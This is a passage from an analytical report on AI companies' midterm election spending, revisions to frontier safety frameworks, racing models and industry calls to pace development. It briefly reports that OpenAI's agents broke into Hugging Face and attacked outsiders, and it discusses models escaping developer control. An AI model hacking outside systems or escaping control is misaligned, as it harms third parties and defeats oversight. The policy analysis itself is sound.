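The rival network, Public First, also says it wants a national standard, but the two networks disagree about what should happen until there is a good one. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* explains that Public First opposes overriding state laws until the federal rules are robust enough to replace them. Delay in Congress suits Public First better, since states can keep legislating in the meantime.

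Each position also suits the companies behind it. OpenAI's investors would save money if states stopped passing laws. Anthropic already publishes much of what the state laws require, so complying costs it little. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in a spending tracker run by the writer Molly White, notes that critics suspect Anthropic of pushing policies that would benefit its business.

### Leading the Future's donors

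Leading the Future, the network's lead committee, had only four contributors in 2025. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) and covering August to December, lists $25 million on 22 August from the management company of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each on 12 September. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, gave $100,000.

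Company money and personal money are hard to separate in the a16z gift. The firm made the payment, but the filing attributes half to each of its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The two men together gave another $25 million on 11 February 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. OpenAI itself does not appear among the donors.

The lead committee passes money to Think Big, which spends on races involving Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A third committee, Building the Future, began running advertisements for supporters of data centres in October 2026. The network also includes Build American AI, a non-profit that does not have to name its donors.

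Leading the Future has repeatedly announced larger sums than its committees disclosed. It said it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS reports, while the lead committee's filing for those months shows $50.3 million, including interest. By April 2026 the announced total had passed $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The super PACs had disclosed $80.8 million by the end of the campaign. The non-profit may have received much of the difference, and some of it may have been pledges that donors did not fulfill.

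Brockman made one such promise. Leading the Future had said the couple would give $50 million, half of it in 2026, but they never gave the second half. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes a message Brockman sent to OpenAI's staff in June, saying he felt "terrible" that the super PAC had become such a distraction for them. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had published a post saying that no outside political group spoke for it.

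Employees seem to have brought this about. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the dispute using internal messages. Stan adds that in July some of the staff pledged a joint gift of over $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports stronger regulation. Brockman had insisted that he gave in a personal capacity, but his colleagues evidently didn't think a president of OpenAI could separate his own politics from the company's.

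### Twenty-five million dollars for MAGA Inc.

Brockman also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) says this made him the group's largest donor of 2025. Trump can't run for a third term, but the gift could still earn his goodwill while his administration was deciding on chip exports, data centres and state AI laws.

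Of the three explanations for a leader's politics, commercial strategy and adaptation to the government fit this gift best. Sincere support for Trump's AI policy is possible too, since Brockman agreed with much of it and had no need to give so much. Whatever the motive, the gift contributed to a backlash against OpenAI. By the organisers' own count, 700,000 people pledged to cancel ChatGPT in a boycott called QuitGPT, though some may not have followed through.

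### Anthropic's money and Amodei's

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, the non-profit parent of three super PACs. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, leads Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. The third, Public First, gives to both parties.

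NPR's report, carried by WYSU (2026), quotes Anthropic as saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation spent vast sums. But Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic prohibited the use of its gift on elections, so headlines saying the super PACs are spending Anthropic's money are inaccurate. The restriction matters less than it seems, though, because a non-profit with $20 million for policy work can spend more of its other donations on campaigns.

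Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC on 4 May. Five other Anthropic employees gave about $2.2 million between them in June, including $400,000 from Jan Leike, a safety researcher. These personal gifts had no such restriction.

Most of the network's other money is anonymous. Public First Action said on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, and a person familiar with the matter said that Anthropic had given nothing since its first $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Between April and June the non-profit gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to filings cited in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Public First Action campaigns for transparency from AI companies, but a voter who looked up who had paid for the PAC's advertisements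 would have found only the non-profit's name, not the names of its donors.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Company money | $100,000 from Perplexity | $20 million from Anthropic, not for elections |
| Personal gifts | $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz, half of it through their firm; $25 million from the Brockmans | $1 million from Amodei; about $2.2 million from five other Anthropic employees |
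| Money without a named source | Up to about $60 million, if donors paid everything the network announced | Up to about $60 million |

Amodei's $1 million is much less than the Brockmans' $50 million for two super PACs. Anthropic's gift is better evidence of his politics, because it went against the Trump administration's policy on state laws in the same month as the Pentagon's deadline. Its timing and cause suggest that he was not trying to please the government.

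### Meta goes to the states

Meta used company money and concentrated on state elections, which decide who writes state AI laws. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker, lists four Meta-funded committees. Forge the Future worked on races in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow on races in Illinois. The American Technology Excellence Project had $45 million, and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California had $20 million. Built In's *The 2026 Midterms Could Decide AI's Future* points out that the California committee's name abbreviates to META.

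By June the four committees had spent only $1.9 million, and the two largest were dormant. A committee that holds $20 million can still influence legislators who wonder where it might spend the money. Because Zuckerberg controls Meta, these sums reflect his decisions more directly than Leading the Future's spending reflects Altman's.

### China for donors, Trump and deportation for voters

Leading the Future talked about national rivalry to donors and the press. At its launch, it promised to oppose policies that would stifle innovation or help China, according to Fortune (2025). Its advertisements for candidates were mostly about other things. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that American Mission ran for Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas. The ad called him a "MAGA warrior" and a "Trump conservative" but never mentioned AI. Its closest reference was a line about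 investing in technology in Texas to "defeat China". American Mission spent about $372,000 on the ad, and Gober won his primary.

The same network's best-known advertisements in Manhattan attacked a Democrat for his past job at Palantir, whose software helps the federal immigration agency find people to deport. Leading the Future praised loyalty to Trump in Texas but attacked a candidate's connection with Trump's deportation policy in New York. This is normal for a single-issue super PAC, because it needs its candidate to win and voters' reasons matter little to it.

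AI was a poor subject for advertisements, since praising it would have annoyed many voters and failed to interest most of the others. In an NBC News poll from March, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. When the research firm Blue Rose asked people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites both findings.

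Public First used the China argument too. Stewart listed keeping advanced technology away from "adversaries like China" among his group's aims, along with protecting children and workers. This reflects Amodei's view that the national interest lies in both restricting America's rivals and regulating its own companies. Leading the Future instead used competition with China as a reason to regulate less. Both networks could appeal to patriotism because that competition doesn't by itself determine how strictly a country should regulate its own AI companies.

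### The primary in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a 35-year-old member of the New York State Assembly and former Palantir employee, entered the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in October 2025. He was a chief author of the RAISE Act, the New York disclosure law that Anthropic supported. The law also requires AI companies to report safety incidents (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). The seat is safely Democratic, so the primary winner could expect to go to Congress.

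Leading the Future named Bores as its first target that November. Its leaders said laws like his would slow American progress and help China win the AI race. The network then attacked him for having worked at Palantir. Bores replied that he had left the company over its work on immigration enforcement. The attack was odd because one of the network's backers, Joe Lonsdale, cofounded Palantir.

By 19 February 2026, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against Bores, and Public First's Democratic committee was putting in its first $450,000 for him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). In the end, Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him, nearly all of its spending against candidates in the whole campaign. Public First's network spent at least $13.2 million supporting him. Rogelberg puts the total from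 all committees favouring AI safety at $19 million, so more than twice as much AI money was spent for Bores as against him.

Bores used the attacks in his own campaign. *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (Bores, 2026) says in its summary that the result would show every other politician "whether AI can be checked at all". His opponents used the money supporting him as an argument against him. In a June debate, Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, suggested that Bores would be beholden to the technology companies backing him (Fortune, 2026).

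Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. Lasher had also cosponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either.

Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Bores, and he lost, but the winner was not someone who would leave AI companies alone. Public First had supported Bores, and the winner agreed with him on most of the issues the group cared about.

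Nobody can say how much the money affected the vote. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports regulation, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash lifted him to within a few thousand votes of winning. That may be partly right, since the attacks made a little-known assemblyman famous, but the $19 million spent supporting him would also have helped almost any candidate. Lasher was the favourite anyway, and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor.

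Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, suggested to Rogelberg that both networks were also addressing politicians elsewhere. In his view, Leading the Future wanted to show legislators that writing an AI law without the industry's help would bring an expensive attack, while Public First wanted to show them that they would have support. Bores warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers, Newsday reports. This is hard to test because legislators who drop a bill out of fear rarely say so. Still, Lasher's win weakened that warning, because it showed that a supporter of the same law could win if the attacks were aimed at someone else.

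### A quieter autumn

After New York, both networks became more cautious. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and Sledge calculates that $21.3 million of this went to supporting or opposing Bores. When Sledge checked the filings in late October, only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to competitive general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and had $34 million left, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis.

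A research director at Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centres. The New York result and Altman's remark in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working both support this explanation. But there are also more ordinary ones. Primaries are cheaper to influence because fewer people vote in them. A network that wants allies in both parties also has reason to stay out of contests between them, since helping one party's candidate antagonises the other party.

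The network also became harder to trace. Bot Mutiny reports that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog says breaks the disclosure rules.

### The results in November

Most of the AI committees' bets in close races failed. White (2026) lists the results race by race in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

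| Race | What AI committees did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future spent over $4 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent just over $1 million for Mike Rogers, a Republican | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | The same group spent $810,000 for Susan Collins, a Republican | Collins lost |
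| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First spent $960,000 for Rhett Marques, a Republican, in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future spent $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, a Republican, in her primary; the Guardrails Alliance later spent $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost in November |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican | Evans lost |
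| Nebraska, Senate | Public First spent $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, a Republican, in his primary | Ricketts won |

The largest spending on a competitive race in November was in South Carolina. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who won, had called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". Some of Graham's support came from Building the Future, the committee for friends of data centres, which gave Andrews more reason to use the nickname. Stan reports that on election day voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats in several important races.

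Even so, the table is weak evidence that AI money puts voters off. Nearly all the losers were Republicans in a year when Republicans did badly everywhere, with or without AI money. Public First's one clear success in a close race was in Colorado, where it spent against a Republican.

### Ninety per cent without trying

A super PAC can back mostly winning candidates without influencing any election. Leading the Future copied its design from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and shares a strategist with it. After the election, a Fairshake spokesman said the candidates it backed had won 86 of 93 races, about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

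By White's count, Fairshake won 84 of its 92 races, or 91%, but only 18 of the 92 were competitive. If its money had made no difference and a coin toss had decided each competitive race, Fairshake would have expected to win 9 of those and 83 overall, or 90%. Even if it had lost all 18, it could have advertised a record of 80%. The share of its spending that went to winners is a better measure. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost.

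Leading the Future's record calls for the same caution, because it spent most of its general election money on safe seats. Axios covered its results in the first primaries in March under the headline *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). The same article mentions that Public First spent $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman in North Carolina, who finished little more than 1,000 votes ahead, with a recount to follow. In a race that close, AI money may have made the difference, as could almost anything else.

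Spending on a representative who was always going to win can still bring influence, because the winner may be grateful, take the donor's calls and remember which committee could have helped an opponent. A donor can also have influence after backing losing candidates. Fairshake's spending in 2024 preceded a federal law that the crypto industry wanted on stablecoins, which are digital coins tied to the value of a currency. An article reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office presents the law as a result of that spending, although Trump also supported the law.

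Legislation is therefore a better test than elections of what the industry's money achieved, and on preemption it achieved little. Attempts to override state laws had repeatedly failed, according to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*. Leading the Future was still asking for a single set of national rules when the votes were counted, and the group ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

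### Lobbying after the votes

Campaign money helps decide who is elected to Congress, and lobbyists then try to influence those members. Meta reported spending roughly $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are much younger and lobby on fewer subjects, reported roughly $3 million each. Totals for 2026 will not be complete until companies file their last quarterly reports in January 2027.

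The Brockmans' gift to Leading the Future was about eight times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in the same year. Anthropic's gift to Public First Action was more than six times what the company spent on lobbying. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a study by a group that wants tighter limits on political money, counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to the industry's super PACs and non-profits before the midterms. Lobbying has an advantage over political advertising for a company whose staff disagree with its president, because a lobbyist can argue for preemption in a private meeting without publicly embarrassing employees.

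## How rivalry entered company safety policies

A safety framework is a company's published policy on the tests and safeguards a model needs before the company continues training it or releases it. Company leaders can rewrite this policy themselves, whereas they need lawmakers to change the law. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all included terms in their frameworks about what they might do if others take fewer precautions. Their leaders often cite China as a reason to move quickly, so it matters whether the frameworks mention China or any other country.

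### Enmity in a simple race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how competition reduces safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety effort, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

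Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who builds the AI, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, there are two teams, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. If μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, but if μ is small, a team can gain a lot by taking fewer safety precautions.

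Suppose both teams have chosen the same s, and one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. It now also wins when the other team was ahead by less than ε, which adds ε/μ to its chance of winning. Winning is worth s to it, and seeing the other team win is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win gains it se. The total benefit is εse/μ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε, which costs it ε/2. Neither team wants to change its choice when the benefit equals the cost:

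s = μ/(2e), or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

This matches the paper's general result for n teams, s = μ/(en). With μ = 1, two teams take full precautions as long as enmity (e) is 0.5 or less. Above that level, safety falls, reaching 0.5 at e = 1, where the race has an even chance of ending in a disaster both teams wanted to avoid. The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 1, worked out from the paper's formulas.

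| Enmity | Two teams, capabilities unknown | Five teams, capabilities unknown | Two teams that know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 20% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 73% | 56% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 67% |

In the model, the danger rises with the number of teams and, more surprisingly, with how much they know about their own and each other's capabilities. When two teams both know their relative capabilities, the more capable one always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its level of safety equals the size of its lead divided by e, the hostility between the teams, so a close race between hostile teams is very dangerous. Frontier companies publish benchmark scores with most releases and know a good deal about each other's capabilities.

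Nationalism can raise e, the model's term for enmity. A leader who thinks a Chinese victory would be almost as bad as an AI disaster will accept more risk to prevent one. Enmity can also arise without national rivalry. In 2017 OpenAI's founders feared that Hassabis would create an AGI dictatorship, though his laboratory, DeepMind, was British and had an American owner.

### What the model leaves out

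Every team in the model feels the same enmity towards every other, so the model can't represent a company that trusts one rival and fears another. Each team chooses its level of safety once and can't make agreements with the others, and no government or customer punishes carelessness. Armstrong and his coauthors also exclude enmity above 1, which would describe a team that prefers disaster to a rival's success. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts all firms equally. In practice, a company whose AI breaks into other people's computers is likely to suffer more than its competitors.

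Racing also leaves less time for safety research, which is a danger even if nobody skips a test. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from the idea that AI is safe as long as its capabilities stay within the range that safety researchers know how to handle. Racing shortens the time developers spend at each level of capability, so researchers have learned less by the time the next level arrives.

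Later models of races between countries disagree about whether countries can avoid racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe is, because it would affect them all and each strongly wants to avoid coming second. Roussel (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The outcome depends heavily on how bad leaders think second place would be, which is as much a political belief as a technical one.

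### From helping a rival to matching one

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a careful project with good values came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the model, this promise would have reduced both OpenAI's enmity towards a careful rival and the number of teams. But OpenAI would presumably have decided for itself whether a rival qualified, so it could always have found a reason to keep competing.

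Euronews (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention the Charter's promise to step aside. The Charter was still on the company's website in June, so OpenAI seems to have stopped repeating the promise without formally withdrawing it.

Anthropic began with a stricter position on responding to careless rivals. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training whenever its models became too capable for the safeguards it had ready, and to plan its finances so that it could afford to pause. In a footnote, it ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse, in order to avoid a "race to the bottom". The one exception for rivals was an extreme emergency, such as a reckless "rogue state" being about to cause a global catastrophe. In that case, Anthropic could imagine loosening its rules substantially,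 but only after consulting governments.

By May 2025 the policy contained a clause that was nearly the opposite of that footnote. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The changelog doesn't list the clause among the revisions of March and May 2025, so it probably dates from the October 2024 rewrite.

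Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 similarly treated some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they would do society little good if only one company adopted them. Google's own adoption might depend on whether other organisations did the same.

OpenAI followed in April 2025 with a "marginal risk" section in its *Preparedness Framework*. If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements for that kind of capability. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer did and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's 2025 clause had no such minimum for safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of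 OpenAI's clause at the time.

OpenAI also takes rivals into account less noticeably, when its internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. It makes this judgement routinely, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce how rivals affected it, so an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a competitor's release had made OpenAI less demanding about safeguards.

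| Policy | How it describes the other side | Companies or countries named as rivals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" | Neither |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" | A type of country, but no particular one |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other relevant organisations | Neither |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "another frontier AI model developer" | Neither |
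| Anthropic, May 2025 | "another actor in the frontier AI ecosystem" | Neither |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | "competitors" | Neither |

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic said its old promises ignored a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

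An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. If it has a significant lead, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at the frontier can make that argument, it will delay until its precautions match or exceed theirs. If a competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

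The appendix has no commitment for a close race against a careless competitor. This is the situation Anthropic is most likely to face, and the one in which the 2013 model predicts the least safety. In the model, a team with a large enough lead takes full precautions but becomes less careful as its lead shrinks. Anthropic's first commitment follows the same pattern, since it applies only while the company believes it has a significant lead.

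Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, confirms that the company dropped its commitment to pause, which concerned future models, but notes that it did not lower any existing safeguard.

The company has since softened the text. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and said this had always been true. It added the point to the policy the same month. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* retains it, stating that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the appendix doesn't cover. The new wording makes Anthropic's intentions clearer but doesn't commit the company to pausing.

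### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei among the signatories, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta, Shengjia Zhao. SmarterX, an AI training company, also names Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence.

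They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop tools for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". They worried about AI systems designing their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of them didn't want a pause, and that the companies were looking for a way to slow down later with support from a third party. The request does not mention any rival company or country.

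Altman responded the next day, telling reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace development and that this was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also said OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's wording, so a company the petition might one day restrain had some influence on its demands. OpenAI and Anthropic both issued official statements supporting the petition. Yet SmarterX reports that OpenAI has an internal target of having AI systems do a significant part of its research by 2028, the kind of automation that worried the signatories.

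Zuckerberg was warning that summer against delaying American releases by even a month. He could have supported building tools for a later slowdown without contradicting himself, but it is hard to imagine him welcoming their use. Some signatories went further than the petition. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." His colleague Alex Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project and feared that governments afraid of falling behind would tolerate catastrophic risks.

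Signing required little of the leaders, because the petition called for action by someone else and set no date. It is still some evidence about Amodei's position. In June, according to Axios, Anthropic had become the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. This is consistent with the February rewrite, because Anthropic won't promise to stop alone but wants a way for everyone to stop together, a position that is also convenient for a company that would rather not stop.

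### Can one company slow down alone?

Semafor reports that by early 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. An Anthropic executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This claim combines two different ideas, that slowing down would harm a company too much and that it would do no good.

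OpenAI soon provided evidence against the first idea. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitored, and described the costs and delays as great.

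OpenAI gave up more by pausing than it would have by signing a petition, but two weeks is a short time even in this industry. The pause also came after OpenAI's own models had attacked outsiders, and after early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. Continuing unchanged could have led to another break-in, so OpenAI may have been protecting itself. The pause shows that a leading company can stop briefly and remain a leader, but it is weaker evidence about whether a company could stop for a year while its competitors released better models.

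The second idea fits some risks better than others. A criminal who wants help making a virus will use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so one company's extra filters achieve little once a comparable unprotected model is available. But a model that escapes its developer's control is dangerous whatever other models exist. If five companies each build a system with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the combined risk is about 4.9%. One company can reduce that to about 3.9% by making its own system perfectly safe, even if the other four change nothing.

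The reasoning behind Anthropic's 2025 clause and OpenAI's section on marginal risk therefore works for misuse but poorly for loss of control. OpenAI's section covers every capability its framework tracks, including AI that improves itself. It also requires that adjustments not meaningfully raise overall risk, which should rule out most adjustments for self-improving AI if OpenAI applies it honestly. Without such a condition, each of the five companies could call its own 1% risk small, and none would reduce it.

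Anthropic's 2026 argument is somewhat different because it depends on the good that a careful company does by staying at the frontier. This has some merit, since researchers need access to advanced models to study them, and Anthropic's first policy encouraged competitors to write their own. But every company can believe that the world would be worse off if it fell behind, and Altman, Amodei and Musk have all reasoned this way.

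### Restraint that others can check

If no company trusts the others to slow down, an outside party has to check that they do. Nolan says the companies want neutral guidance, backed by governments, to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. Some experts suggest a deal like nuclear arms control, in which countries accept equal limits and inspect each other's compliance. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic says the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough. It also wants countries to harmonise their rules. The standards body that Hassabis proposed in July could coordinate a slowdown among American companies.

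The lawmakers who wrote three of the strongest state AI safety laws didn't want to wait for the federal government. In a letter of 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on all frontier laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for pacing AI development. A voluntary agreement would be faster than a treaty, but companies could leave it when it became inconvenient. It might also break antitrust law unless the government approved it, because competitors would be agreeing to delay their products.

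*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing makes companies more secretive and public debate harder. But the 2013 model suggests that teams become more reckless when they know how close their rivals are. An inspector could avoid this by examining each company without telling the others what it found. Armstrong and his coauthors also warned that secrecy can prevent the trust an agreement needs, so inspectors would probably have to publish whether companies were complying, even if they kept capabilities confidential.

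Competition with China does more to limit how long American companies could slow down than to prevent them from slowing down at all. If the American lead was several months, as Anthropic estimated in May 2026, a verified pause of a few weeks by all the American companies would have preserved most of it without causing any of them to lose ground to the others. A year-long pause would have needed Chinese participation or much tighter chip controls. Leaders who cite China as a reason not to pause at all are overlooking shorter pauses, which depend mainly on cooperation between a few American companies and the US government.

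### Competitors, Washington and China

Anthropic's 2026 revision is the best explained of the companies' policy changes. In a post announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it said its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. Second, the political climate had become "anti-regulatory". Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited as an example a RAND standard for security against the most capable state hackers, which RAND considered impossible to meet at the time.

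Foreign governments therefore matter in Anthropic's reasoning mainly as possible thieves of its models. Anthropic does not argue in the new policy that China must lose the race, although Amodei had made a version of that argument in an essay a month earlier. He may well have had China in mind when he approved the text. But competition among American companies is enough to explain the revision, because even if every Chinese developer disappeared, OpenAI and Google would still be close enough to prevent Anthropic from claiming the significant lead that its commitment to delay requires.

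Government priorities also played a part. In 2023, Anthropic hoped that evidence of danger would persuade governments to impose safeguards on everyone. In 2026, it wrote that officials had come to prioritise competitiveness and economic growth. Some of that priority reflects Washington's fear of China, so beliefs about China may have affected Anthropic's policy indirectly, by helping to keep Congress from passing regulation.

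The new policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline. The timing is probably a coincidence, not evidence of a concession to the Pentagon. The promise to pause training had little to do with the military uses in dispute, and Amodei is unlikely to have weakened it to please Hegseth and then refused his demand two days later.

The companies wrote very little about customers and investors, though these must have mattered. In 2023 Anthropic promised to keep existing models available to its partners during any pause. By 2026 it had far more customers and large computing bills, so a long pause would have been much more expensive. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was improving models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. The move to automated tests owes more to how often OpenAI released products than to any particular rival.

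Google's motives are unclear. It published its February 2025 framework on the same day that Hassabis defended dropping the company's weapons pledge by saying that democracies should lead in AI. The two decisions could share a motive, but Google justified them differently. The framework argues that some safeguards work only if everyone adopts them, which would apply just as well to a race between California companies.

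OpenAI's clause of April 2025 is the hardest to attribute to either Chinese or American competition. OpenAI adopted it three months after DeepSeek released R1, and one month after citing China in a request to Washington for lighter regulation. A powerful Chinese open-weight model without safeguards would be an obvious reason to use the clause. But Google and Anthropic had already adopted similar terms, apparently before R1 in Anthropic's case. American competitors could also trigger the clause, and xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report in July 2025. OpenAI has not said which kind of rival it had in mind.

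## Studies of how AI executives talk about nation and technology

Leaders of frontier AI companies often name a country as a rival in their essays, testimony and submissions to officials, though none of the companies' safety frameworks does so. Selective quotation from this material can make almost any executive sound like a nationalist. A few academics have tried to be more systematic by choosing texts according to a rule or working through a whole series of hearings.

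### Scoring faith in technology

The most elaborate of these studies, *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025), is about technology rather than the nation. Pérez-Urbina looked for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems, a "doctrine" he divides into four habits: seeing social problems as technical ones, looking for a single fix, assuming technology beats every other approach, and placing almost religious confidence in it.

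He began with 19 people: the chief executives and chief technology officers of Nvidia and of the five companies with the largest shares of the generative AI market, the managing partners of four venture capital firms that had backed OpenAI or Anthropic, and Musk and Zuckerberg. He then searched for book chapters, opinion articles and blog posts of at least 750 words, published since 2017, in which they discussed the effects of technology on society. He found 32 and kept two by each of the seven people who had written the most and most often.

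| Author | Dates of the two texts | What Pérez-Urbina found |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | July and September 2024 | Moderately favourable to the doctrine, then extremely |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | November 2023 and October 2024 | Strongly opposed, then optimistic with reservations |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | June and October 2023 | Favourable and one-sided both times |
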